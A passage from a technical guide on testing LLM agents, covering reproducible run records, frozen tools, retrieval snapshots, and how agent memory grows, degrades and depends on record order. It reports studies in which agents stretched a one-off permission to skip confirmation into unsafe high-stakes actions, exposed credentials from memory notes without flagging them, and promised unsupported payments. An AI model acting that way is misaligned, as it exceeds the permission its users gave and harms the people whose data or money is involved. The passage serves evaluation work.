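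Anthropic advises testers to set and report both the memory a container is guaranteed and the amount at which the system kills it. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than the noise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this approach to set the limits for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours.

Testers also need to decide how to handle broken runs before they see the results, because otherwise they can too easily blame an unwelcome failure on the server. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by a failure at the model's provider, but counts those in which the agent itself used up the memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) repeats any run that an infrastructure error cut short.

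### Live tools or frozen tools

Once a tester can restore the starting state, the agent's tools can either work inside it or reach out to live data. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, sets out a protocol that covers both. It requires the tester to fix or specify:

- the case, the prompt and the model;
- the tool definitions and the state of the environment;
- the rule for stopping, and the parser, which is the code that extracts a decision from the model's text.

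The tester also records the sampling settings that the program sent to the provider, which may differ from the intended ones. If tools can change the environment, the tester resets it between attempts. Every attempt stays in the record, including those the program retried.

With live tools, two runs may differ because the agent behaved differently or because the data changed. Freezing the tools rules out the second cause. To freeze a tool, the tester needs either a working copy of it or a list of stored answers with a rule for requests that aren't on the list, since the agent may make a request nobody recorded.

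Khatchadourian illustrated the protocol with 2,957 existing runs, three or eight per case, in which agents assessed invented bank alerts and data errors. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. On the bank alerts, GPT-OSS 20B was more consistent in its order of tools (92% of cases) than in its decisions (86%). A tester who compared only decisions, or only tool names, would have missed some of the changes. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-OSS 20B ran each case eight times and so had more chances to vary than Claude Sonnet 4, which ran each case three times.

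These results test only the protocol's comparison of records. Khatchadourian made no new runs, so the figures can't show how much a frozen environment or a reset helps. But the old logs show why the protocol requires so much detail. They listed a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, although the program never sent one. When the parser couldn't find a decision, the program filled in a default without marking it, so when two decisions match, they may both be defaults.

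The follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), tests more of the protocol. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases, using fixed data and tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. For both models, about 95% of decisions matched the most common one for their case. When the comparison covered every tool call with its inputs and results, agreement fell to 52% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 45% for Claude Sonnet 5. Changing data can't explain the disagreement, because the tools were frozen. But the study had no matching runs on live tools, so it can't show how much variation the freezing removed.

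### Saving what the agent reads

In all three runs of one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up how earlier errors of the same kind had turned out. In the first run, it used a different search term from the other two and found nothing. In the other two, it received an entry about 50 earlier cases, all escalated to a person. It then escalated the case in all three runs.

This case shows the difference between saving the text an agent reads and saving the index behind it, meaning the stored documents and the software that selects and ranks them. An investigator needs the text from the first run, which shows what the model was given. That text doesn't include results for the other search term, so the tester needs the index for a live rerun.

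Saving the index alone isn't enough either. In *VistaHop* (2026), a program cuts each web page to 30,000 characters and a second model summarises it, so the same page could reach the agent in different words. It is safest to save both the index and the text the agent read, along with the queries, ranked results and time of each search. The text takes up little space, and a company can usually copy its own document index, but few teams can copy a web search engine. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a snapshot of the web dated 1 October 2026. This fixes the pages, but it doesn't control the search ranking or the model's prior knowledge.

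Each document also needs a date and a list of who could read it. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) asks whether an employee called Morgan could have known, from what Morgan had access to on 5 March, that the customer Acme was likely to leave. Acme appears in a report dated 12 March. An agent that uses this report to answer "yes" has relied on something Morgan couldn't have seen, even if Acme was about to leave. A February report that only the sales team could open would cause the same problem if Morgan wasn't on that team. Filtering by creation date doesn't fully solve the date problem, because a document created on 3 March may include a paragraph added on the 12th, so the index has to keep earlier versions.

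A tester can hide the later documents to see whether the agent can answer from what Morgan had. The tester can also leave them in place, as Flynt does, and check whether the agent used them or kept to the evidence Morgan had. This second test is closer to the situation of an agent searching a company's current files.

User messages are easy to save with their exact wording, attachments and times. But a saved reply may make no sense if the agent asks a different question in the next run. For live reruns, the tester can instead use a model to simulate the user, and save the model, its instructions and the facts it may reveal.

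Work from other agents can matter even more. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five coding agents their usual requests but started them from files that an earlier agent had wrongly submitted as finished. On one set of tasks, success was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start. GLM-5.3-Flash dropped from 68.9% to 15.4%, falling behind Qwen-3.8-Flash, which it had beaten by 17.8 points when both started clean. All the inherited work was faulty, so the drop after a typical handover would probably be smaller. The requests and tests were the same in both conditions, so a tester who saved only those could not have explained the lower scores. Li and colleagues restored each starting state by applying the earlier agent's saved changes to a fresh copy, then checked that the original tests still failed.

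### When a frozen environment misleads

*Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises against relying on live outside services, so that a task behaves the same whenever someone runs it. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that on live websites, new content can make the stored correct answer wrong, and barriers against automated visitors can block the test. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks agents' answers against current web pages, so a correct answer can lose marks when a price changes. To measure this effect, the study judged the same answers again 20 and 30 days later. Comparisons between agents stayed largely stable, which suggests that live pages may be good enough for choosing the better of two agents, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether one agent meets a fixed pass mark.

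Freezing also removes changes that the agent will face once deployed. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) tested systems that extract facts from websites on pages saved in the early 2010s and on the same pages in November 2025, using only pages where the correct answer had not changed. With GPT-4o, the F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, was an average of 15.14% lower on the newer pages for existing methods and 8.15% lower for the paper's own. The comparison covers only 100 pages. It also spans more than a decade, so a snapshot from last month should be far less misleading.

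A frozen environment can also look artificial if its parts come from different dates. Jain describes a test based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The container already included a repaired version, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. To avoid such clues, the clock, software, documents and messages all have to match the same date. Restricting access to the web or a project's history can also be unrealistic, and Jain accepts that some tests should let agents search them because that is part of the job.

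A tester can get some of the benefits of both a fixed environment and a current one by keeping an old snapshot for comparing versions of the agent and taking a new one at regular intervals. Running the same agent from both snapshots, with the same model version and limits, gives an estimate of how much the change in the environment affects its pass rate.

### A record for one run

The following record describes an invented run of the New York refund request.

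| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Refund test 417, attempt 1 of 20; no retries; real start 12 November 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Task and grader | Request version 3; grader version 8, which checks the final database |
| Model | Provider's name for the fixed version; temperature 1.0 intended and sent; no seed available |
| Scaffold | Code version, full prompt, tool definitions and parser; limit of 40 steps |
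| Image and host | Container digest; host's kernel version and processor type |
| Files | Snapshot name and fingerprint; all programs stopped before saving |
| Database | Export of orders and payments, with fingerprint |
| Documents | Index built on 30 October; search software version; dates and permitted readers for each document |
| Tools | Exact package versions, with copies in the image; substitute payment service, version 5 |
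| Permissions | Test account can read orders and refund up to $200; cannot open staff notes |
| Clock | Starts at 21:30 on 31 October 2026, New York time, and runs at normal speed |
| Network | Blocked, except for the model provider and the substitute payment service |
| Limits | 2 processors and 4 GB of memory guaranteed; killed at 12 GB; 30 minutes |
| Incoming messages | Customer's exact words and times; simulated customer's model and instructions; note from the agent that sorts requests, with that agent's version |
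| Memory state | Empty |
| Trajectory | Every prompt, model output, tool call, input, result and error, in order |
| Outcome | Refund of $48 in the database; pass; grader's log |

The fingerprints only show whether something has changed, so another team needs the image, files, database export and index themselves to restore the run. The original team should replace passwords and customers' personal details before the run, so that the saved copies match what the agent saw. The second team loads everything, takes a snapshot before the agent's first step and compares the snapshot's fingerprints with those in the record. It should then check that the grader fails the untouched starting state and passes a known correct solution.

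The team also needs to know that the trajectory is complete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from copies of 48 records. Repeated runs still matched perfectly, because each had lost the same call. Khatchadourian detected the missing call in all 48 by comparing the copies with a separate log that the program made as each tool finished.

Jarmak attaches each verdict to the versions of the agent's output, the grader and the environment. If one of these changes later, Terminal-Bench's version rule determines which old results remain usable. A change to anything the agent works with, including its memory limit, requires new runs. If only the grader changes, testers can regrade the saved runs. A correction to the documentation does not affect the results.

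## Testing an agent as its memory grows

The refund run in that record started with an empty memory. After six months of use, the same agent might have notes on thousands of cases, and those notes could change how it handles an identical request. A tester can measure this change by saving copies of the memory at several points and running the same requests from each copy.

### Where memory can go wrong

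Memory can change an agent's behaviour at four stages. The agent or its scaffold writes a record of a session, stores it (and may later merge, shorten or delete it), and retrieves some of it for a new request. The model then uses the retrieved text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the stage matters. A simulated user mentions that their budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Many sessions later, the user mentions that Alex's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. When the user asks which bank their own app works with, six of seven memory systems answer StarlingBank.

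The systems gave this answer for different reasons. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, had stored the sentence about StarlingBank with "it" as the subject and no record of what "it" referred to. It had also stored nothing linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack, so the failure happened when it saved the facts. A simpler system had kept every message, but its search missed the ones showing that CoinWatch belonged to Alex, so better search would fix that system but not Mem0.

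Even when the right record is available, the model may not act on it. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent remembers that a user is allergic to pollen but ignores the allergy when planning a spring outing. A model can also apply a record too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor clean-up. In a later session, the agent faced a high-stakes task with no memory, with a transcript of the clean-up, or with its own note about it. The transcript preserves the original setting, so any harm it causes comes from how the model uses it. Across four sets of tasks, two Claude models took unsafe actions in under 1% of runs with no memory, 10% to 60% with the transcript, and 35% to 81% with the note. Most notes had turned a one-off permission into a standing rule. But a note's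 breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so testers still have to run the agent as well as read its notes.

The number of records is also a poor guide to how much memory matters. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same memory tool for 30 days of simulated trading at live market prices. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one entry, which it kept reusing. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 93 entries. A judge model rated their content highly but gave Gemini the lowest score for using them.

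### Why a rising count of failures can mislead

The obvious way to look for memory problems is to leave an agent running and count its failures. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this with an email assistant working through the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The 1,867 emails ran from January 2000 to August 2001. Over that period, the assistant's total of safety violations, such as leaking private information, kept rising. But the total also rose for an assistant without memory, because the emails themselves had changed. As the company approached collapse, more arrived and their subjects became more sensitive. (A running total can't fall, but a monthly rate would have had the same problem.)

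The assistants with memory committed more violations than the one without, so memory probably did some harm. The plot can't show whether that harm grew as the memory grew.

When actions have lasting effects, running a second agent without memory alongside the first only partly isolates the effect of memory. Zhao and colleagues compared each trading agent with a version of itself that had no memory. Over the full period, the return with memory was 2.91 percentage points higher for Grok 4.20 and 6.50 points lower for Qwen3-Max. But once the two versions hold different investments, they face different risks, and one lucky trade can affect the comparison for weeks. A cleaner test starts both versions from the same position each time and changes only the memory.

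### The trigger-probe protocol

Al-Tawaha and colleagues use such a test, which they call a trigger-probe protocol:

1. Reset the agent and empty its memory.
2. Feed it the first *l* interactions of a recorded history, letting it write to memory as usual.
3. Freeze the memory as a snapshot.
4. Give the agent a fixed set of test requests, or probes, in read-only mode, so that none of them enters the memory.
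5. Give the same probes to the same model, with the same settings but no memory.
6. Count a violation as memory-induced only if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
7. Increase *l* and repeat with the same probes.

For n probes, the result at each memory age is

q(l) = (1/n) × Σ U(x, l)

where U(x, l) is 1 if probe x produces a memory-induced violation after l interactions, and 0 otherwise. Because the probes stay the same, changes in the incoming mail can't produce a trend through the test requests themselves.

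The no-memory control matters even when an agent with memory fails often. On one group of tasks in *The Memory Trap*, Claude Sonnet 5 acted unsafely in 63% of runs with its own notes and in 33% of runs with no memory. Memory therefore added 30 percentage points, but a tester without the control might have attributed the full 63% to memory.

Step 6 compares only one response with memory to one without it, so chance alone can produce a difference. Suppose memory has no effect, and the agent responds unsafely to a probe 20% of the time in both conditions. It will still be unsafe with memory and safe without it in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs. Matching the unsafe content to a retrieved record should remove many of these cases. The step also ignores violations that memory prevents, so q(l) measures only the harm from memory. Both problems can be avoided by running each probe several times in each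 condition and subtracting the violation rate without memory from the rate with it.

The same design can measure improvement. *ManimAgent* (2026) runs fixed probes on an agent that makes visual teaching material, with the agent's memory frozen at four sizes, from empty to 200 records.

### What the protocol found

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two simulated histories of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. They ran 40 probes after every 200 interactions. The rate of memory-induced violations generally rose as the memory grew. On the simulated histories, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely through old records, but stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a short-term memory that favours recent records. The Enron rates were lower but followed the same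 pattern.

Designs that often retrieve summaries also tended to do worse. In one case, two emails listed severance payments of £15,000 for employee A and £25,000 for employee B. The memory system combined them into a range for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent replied, "You will receive £20,000", a promise that neither email supported.

The researchers also tested two agents, OpenClaw and SecLaw, that keep their memory in plain text files. Each of the 20 probes asked for a routine developer task. The agent already had a note for the task, but following it would expose a password or other credential. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated records, and a program searched the agent's replies, files and tool calls for the credentials. Violations increased with the amount of unrelated records in all seven combinations of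 model and platform, and none of the agents flagged the problem. The dangerous note never changed, so the extra records seem to have made the agents less careful.

These tests are too small for finer comparisons. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, or two probes and six. Even if the two OpenClaw violations were on probes that also produced violations on SecLaw, the four remaining differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

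### How far to trust the rates

The choice of probes, the judge and the number of probes all weaken the main results. The researchers built a set of hard probes from requests that had caused a violation in at least one memory design during a pilot, so violation rates on this set overstate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Rates on a random sample of requests were lower, but they also rose as memory grew.

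A language model judged whether each office assistant's response was unsafe, and it raised many false alarms. A person checked 855 pairs of responses, 161 of which the automated method had labelled as memory-induced violations. The person agreed with 81 of those labels and found no violations that the method had missed. On the university history, the person agreed with only 29% of the labels. The true rates could therefore be half the published ones or less.

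Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes don't depend on the size of the memory and so can't produce the rising trend. Their audit gives some reason for doubt. Among the responses the person considered safe, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of those written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If some retrieved records cause these false alarms, a larger memory may supply more such records. Comparing the false alarm rates at early and late checkpoints would show whether it does. The credential tests also showed a rise, without using a judge, which makes it more likely that the trend is real, although they measure a different kind of failure.

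Forty probes also give only a rough estimate. At a rate of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.08 if the probes are treated as a sample from a wider population of requests. Comparisons between two ages are more precise because both use the same probes.

### Finding the stage that failed

Once a tester knows that performance has worsened, the next step is to find out why. Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench for this purpose. Its main tests simulate 50 sessions with a user, about 122,000 tokens in all, and check the agent's answers against a key without using a judge. The basic facts all appear in the first eight sessions, so later losses come from what happens afterwards. The benchmark measures four ways in which memory can degrade, which it calls ageing:

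- Compression is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50, whether the system never stored them or lost them later.
- Interference is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory but have many similar records around them.
- Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.
- Maintenance is the extra share of stored facts lost after an operator's intervention, such as replacing the model that writes the memory.

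The table gives these losses for some of the ten memory systems with GPT-6 Luna, averaged over 18 simulated histories. Lower is better.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all past messages | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS (message pages, topic summaries and a user profile) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
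| SimpleMem (extracted facts with planned searches) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Notebook that the model edits itself | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| One summary, rewritten after every session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return outdated ones, while systems that summarise tend to lose facts instead. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that no system is best on all four measures, but some of the gaps are small. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the self-edited notebook had a loss above 0.06 on any measure, so memory doesn't have to degrade much over 50 sessions, at least for questions whose answer is a name or number.

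A stronger model improves only the stages it carries out. At session 50, GPT-4o mini answered 19% of fact questions correctly from its own notebook, and GPT-6 Luna answered 87%. When both relied on a search through past messages, they answered 58% and 62%, because a stronger model can't use a message that the search didn't return.

Losses can also be sudden. In one history, the user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4, and the system that kept a single summary answered correctly about it at six checkpoints, up to session 30. Over that time, the line about the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the growing summary, and by session 35 the summary's length limit had cut it off. In another run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in one update and kept five.

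#### Swapping the model that writes the memory

To measure maintenance losses, the researchers replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the swap. The model that answered questions stayed the same. Systems that store messages or extracted facts hardly changed, but some that rewrite their memory changed a great deal. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from the older Haiku 4.5 in the system that summarises older sessions, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did without the swap. In the self-edited notebook, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna saved 21 points, and the reverse swap cost 18. A model upgrade can therefore damage an existing memory even if the new model is better overall. (Some of these averages are rough. The 0.24 for the single summary has a standard deviation of 0.50 across the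 18 histories.)

#### Substituting a perfect stage

To find the stage that failed, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. P1 is the agent as deployed. In P2, a perfect search hands the model every relevant record in the agent's own memory. P3 bypasses the memory and hands over the relevant messages from the original conversation. In P2 and P3, the model also receives the competing facts, without any mark to show which is right. Accuracy under the three conditions gives three errors:

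- retrieval error = P2 − P1
- writing error = P3 − P2
- use error = 1 − P3

For example, if accuracy is 60% under P1, 75% under P2 and 98% under P3, retrieval accounts for 15 points of the lost accuracy, writing for 23 and use for 2. In the StarlingBank example, the system that stored every message gave the right answer under P2, whereas Mem0 did so only under P3. Some systems place their whole memory in the prompt, so they have no search to replace. For these, the researchers check whether the memory text still contains the answer. They say the results indicate which stage likely failed but don't divide the errors exactly between stages.

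GPT-6 Luna failed on at most 3% of questions at session 50 when it was given only the relevant messages. When the researchers mixed those messages into the material that Mem0 had retrieved, the error rate rose to 20%. Testing with clean evidence therefore makes the use stage look better than it is in practice. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *MemTrace* and conclude that use is the main bottleneck. When the 13 memory set-ups they tested failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing. Their test also includes questions about how a fact changed and questions with false premises, which may explain some of the disagreement.

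Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a task depended on a remembered fact than when the user asked for the fact directly. An agent that can name the user's nutritionist may still leave the name blank when it drafts an email to the nutritionist. Agents were also poor at answering questions that depend on a whole series of changes. After a detail had changed 30 times, GPT-6 Luna, given the entire history, stated the current value correctly 83% of the time but counted the versions correctly only 6% of the time. A shop that limits each customer to three refunds should therefore keep the count in a database.

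AgingBench's histories are artificial, and some reuse the same background conversations, so they are not fully independent. An audit flagged 3.7% of the benchmark's questions as possibly flawed. These problems could matter for a loss of 0.03 but matter little for one of 0.85.

### The best memory after three weeks may not be the best after nine

A short test can also lead a company to choose the wrong memory design. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared memory designs on nine weeks of simulated chats and emails from six users. The questions covered the same topics at weeks 3, 6 and 9, and the expected answers matched the facts as of each date. Each figure below is the percentage of 324 answers that a judge model marked correct.

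| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated notes with a size limit | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Search by similarity | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Network of linked facts, no size limit | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Linked facts plus curated notes | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Full history in the prompt | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| No memory | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

At week 3, the curated notes beat the linked facts by about 5 points, but by week 9 they were 12 points behind. The notes had a fixed size, so the system discarded older material to make room. On questions about the earliest events, accuracy with the notes fell from 96.3% to 72.2%. An agent with the full history in its prompt got 160 of 162 such answers right across the three dates, so the drop came from discarding material, not from the length of the history.

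The full-history agent also improved overall, from 82.4% to 88.9%, although it had no memory system that could improve. The later questions were probably somewhat easier to answer from the record, which may also explain part of the linked facts' rise from 75.9% to 90.4%. This would be the Enron problem in reverse. Comparing designs at the same date avoids it.

The evidence for the reversal is suggestive but limited, because there were only six users. The shift towards linked facts appeared for five users and was zero for the sixth (p = 0.063). When a second, stricter judge model marked every answer again, the shift appeared for all six (p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six users). However, the second judge ranked the full history above the combined design at week 9, while the first ranked the combined design higher. All the answers came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the ranking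 might differ with another model.

### A test plan for a refund agent

Suppose a refund agent handles 100 cases a week, and its operator wants to keep the same memory for 26 weeks. The tester could build a history of 2,600 cases and take snapshots of the memory after 0, 50, 100, 300, 1,000 and 2,600. The early snapshots are closer together because 50 new cases make up a larger share of a small memory. The tester should also take a snapshot just before and just after any event likely to change the memory abruptly, such as reaching its size limit, a switch to a new model for writing notes, or a change in the refund policy. The last snapshot should come after at least as many cases as the agent will handle with that memory in service.

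Twenty of the 40 probes could be a random sample of ordinary requests, and the other 20 could target known dangers, such as a refund claim that resembles an earlier exception. The tester should report the two groups' results separately, since only the random sample shows how the agent handles ordinary requests. Each probe should require the agent to handle a case, not recite the policy. To test a badly kept memory as well, the tester can add outdated and contradictory records at known rates, as *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) does.

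Running each of the 40 probes ten times at six ages takes 2,400 runs. The agent without memory needs only one set of 400 runs, since it doesn't have to be tested at each age, which brings the total to 2,800. Apart from memory, it should have the same prompt and tools as the agent with memory. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), the no-memory condition and the next one also use different sets of prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory. A third condition, with harmless, irrelevant records of the same total length as the real memory, would show whether the memory's content or just its size causes trouble.

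#### Keeping the probes out of the memory

A probe can change a memory without adding anything to it, because some systems update their records when the agent reads them. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) notes that Generative Agents, one of the eight designs in the trigger-probe study, updates how recent a memory is on access. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, built an add-on that deliberately makes selected records harder to retrieve. Its simplest version counts how often a search returns each record and reduces the record's score accordingly:

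new score = original score × (1 − λ × n / (n + κ))

Here n is the count, λ sets the largest possible reduction, and κ sets how quickly it takes effect. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 5, a record that five probes have retrieved loses a quarter of its score, and the sixth probe may not retrieve it. In tests of five memory systems on two benchmarks, counting retrievals alone changed benchmark scores by between −1.07 and +2.87 points, although the stored text stayed the same.

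The safest approach is to give every run its own copy of the snapshot and delete the copy afterwards. Zhu and colleagues use a copy for MemoryOS, whose state changes during retrieval. *AgenticSTS* turns off memory writes and ties its stores to one identified version. This is simpler, but it can alter the behaviour of an agent that normally takes notes during a task and reads them back. With a disposable copy, the agent can write as usual. The tester also needs to stop any background job that reorganises the memory and set the clock to the snapshot's date, since some searches favour recent records. Comparing the original snapshot's fingerprint before and after the test will show whether the snapshot changed.

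#### Reading the curve

If the violation rate rises with memory age while the no-memory rate stays flat, the tester can say that accumulating this history made the agent worse on these probes. The tester can't tell from the curve alone which records were harmful or what will happen beyond the last snapshot. Replacing the agent's retrieval with perfect retrieval can narrow down the cause. Another history of the same length could give a different curve, partly because the order of records can matter, so the tester needs to test several histories before making a general claim.

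The no-memory agent faces the same probes in the same frozen environment throughout, so its true rate shouldn't change. The tester can check this by spreading the agent's 400 runs over the whole test period. If the measured rate changes by more than chance would explain, something else has changed, perhaps the provider's model, and the tester has to find the cause before interpreting the memory results.

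A flat curve shows only that the test found no deterioration on these probes up to the oldest snapshot. If a random sample of 40 requests, each run once, produces no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. A flat total can also hide a serious decline in one area. Spencer's curated notes lost less than 3 points overall, but their accuracy on the earliest events fell by 24 points. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) likewise found that similar overall scores can hide very different behaviour over time. The tester should therefore plot each type of request separately. The tester should also check whether the agent still succeeds at tasks that need old records, because a memory that discards everything after a week may produce a flat violation curve and still be useless to a customer whose claim began a month ago.

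## Testing whether the order and form of past records change behaviour

Suppose the refund agent passes its memory tests, and its operator then moves the memory to a new database. The export lists old cases by customer number instead of by the date the agent stored them. The operator may also merge memory records from two shops, or have a model summarise cases more than a year old. After any of these changes, the earlier test result may no longer apply.

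It may not, even if every record survives the export. Many memory systems decide what to keep, merge or summarise as each record arrives, so the same records in a different order can produce a different memory. (Software testers know a similar problem from tests whose results depend on which tests ran before them.)

### Building the same memory twice

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, describe a way to find out whether order matters and where it takes effect. The tester starts with a fixed set of records and a question about them:

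1. Build one memory from the records in their original order and another from the same records in reverse. The text, dates and settings stay the same, and the memory system doesn't see the question.
2. Compare which source records each memory supplies for the question.
3. Compare the full text that each memory puts in front of the model.
4. Have the same model answer several times from each memory, and compare the answers.
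5. If one memory has lost a record that supports the correct answer, put it back and ask again. Separately, insert a different record from the same user that doesn't support the answer, keeping the prompt the same length.

In one example, a simulated user has four conversation records, and the question is about the user's experience of budgeting. The first record describes the joy of creating a budget and supports the correct answer. The fourth describes later financial activities and doesn't support it. The memory system groups records that share enough words and keeps only the latest arrival in each group. It puts all four records in one group, so in the original order only the fourth survives and the model loses its only evidence for the correct answer. When the order is reversed, the first record arrives last and survives. Restoring the first record to the memory built from the original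 order tests whether its loss caused the wrong answer. Inserting the second record instead tests whether any change of record would have had the same effect.

#### Subtracting ordinary disagreement

Two answers can differ even when the memories are identical, because the model's output varies. Step 4 therefore needs a correction:

order effect = disagreement between the two memories − average disagreement within each memory

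Suppose the agent approves the refund in 90% of runs with the first memory and 30% with the second. Two runs with different memories disagree 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Two runs with the first memory disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and two with the second 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), an average of 30%. The order effect is the difference between 66% and 30%, or 36 percentage points. If both memories led to the same mix of decisions, the order effect would be zero on average, however much the agent's decisions varied between runs.

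Xu and colleagues applied the test to 63 questions from 29 simulated users, each with four to seven records. With the system from the budgeting example, which they call a compactor, answers from different memories disagreed 63.0% of the time and answers from the same memory disagreed 10.1% of the time. The order effect is the difference, 52.9 percentage points.

The test used only questions whose correct answer shouldn't depend on the order of the records. A question about which of two preferences came later would not qualify. A language model screened 146 candidates twice, separately, and accepted 70 and 77. Only 25 passed a third reading, so it is uncertain which questions qualify. But the order effect was still 43 points on the 24 questions that passed all three.

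#### Restoring the lost record

The restoration test covers only the questions for which one memory had lost exactly one supporting record and the researchers could match all four prompts. The table gives the model's accuracy with the compactor and with a system that keeps the three latest arrivals.

| Memory system | Record present | Record lost | Record restored | Other record inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
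| Compactor (33 questions, 21 users) | 0.875 | 0.210 | 0.881 | 0.280 |
| Three latest arrivals (36 questions, 18 users) | 0.940 | 0.269 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 0.25, and the model did about that well without the supporting record. With the compactor, a close match between "present" and "restored" is to be expected, because restoring the record recreated exactly the same prompt in 62 of 66 cases. The gap between 0.881 with the record and 0.280 without it is more informative, because it shows that the model needed this particular record. It doesn't show how much reordering a memory usually affects performance, since the researchers chose these questions because the evidence had gone missing.

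The table's figures come from GPT-5.6 Luna. Three other GPT models gave similar results, with accuracy rising by 0.76 to 0.81 when the record lost by the compactor was restored. Accuracy rose by only 0.21 for the small open model Qwen3-8B, because it makes poor use of the record even when it has it.

#### What average accuracy can hide

For the system that keeps the three latest records, reversing the order in which records arrived changed average accuracy on the 63 questions by only 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. But answers from memories built from the two orders disagreed 58.6% of the time, compared with 9.3% for answers from the same memory. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so an operator who compared only the averages would have approved the new order.

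Reversal can also improve accuracy. It raised the compactor's accuracy by 44 points because the useful records tended to come early in these conversations and the compactor keeps late arrivals. A rule that kept the first arrival in each group would do better with the original order. Xu and colleagues also used LongMemEval-S, a set of 470 questions with histories of 38 to 62 sessions. When the memory held only the eight latest arrivals, reversal lowered accuracy on this set from 0.206 to 0.081. Accuracy fell most on questions about facts that had changed, because importing the sessions in reverse discards the newest ones.

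The compactor uses arrival order twice, first to group the records and then to choose which record to keep from each group. Reversing the order changed the surviving sources for all 63 questions when order affected only the choice of record, and for four questions when it affected only the grouping. Sorting the records into a fixed order before both steps removed the effect completely.

In other designs, reversal causes changes that are easier to miss. A system modelled on MemoChat, which summarises conversations by topic, drew on the same sources for 62 of the 63 questions after reversal, but the text it gave the model changed every time. A tester who compared only source records would have missed almost all of these changes. The effect on answers was much smaller, at 5.9 points. In A-MEM, which keeps notes with tags and descriptions, reversal changed the tags and descriptions but never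 the prompt, so comparing prompts would not have revealed the difference. Those changes could not have affected the answers, though they might matter if a later version of the agent searched by tag.

### Moving records, scores and names separately

A migration can change records as well as reorder them. Suppose a team merges two logs of experiments in which strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1. The merge might move A's record, rename both strategies, or attach A's score to B. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests these changes separately by rebuilding the memory from an altered log and giving the agent the same choice as before.

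| Change to the log | What happens to A and B | What a different decision shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign scores | A now has 0.1 and B has 0.9 | The agent uses the scores |
| Move intact records | A keeps 0.9 and B keeps 0.1, but they change places | Position matters |
| Rename consistently | Both get new names in the log and in the menu of choices | The names themselves matter |
| Move names only | The names change places while the scores stay put | Position or the link between name and score matters |

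An agent that learns from experience should respond to the first change. If it relies only on each action's scores, it should ignore the second and third.

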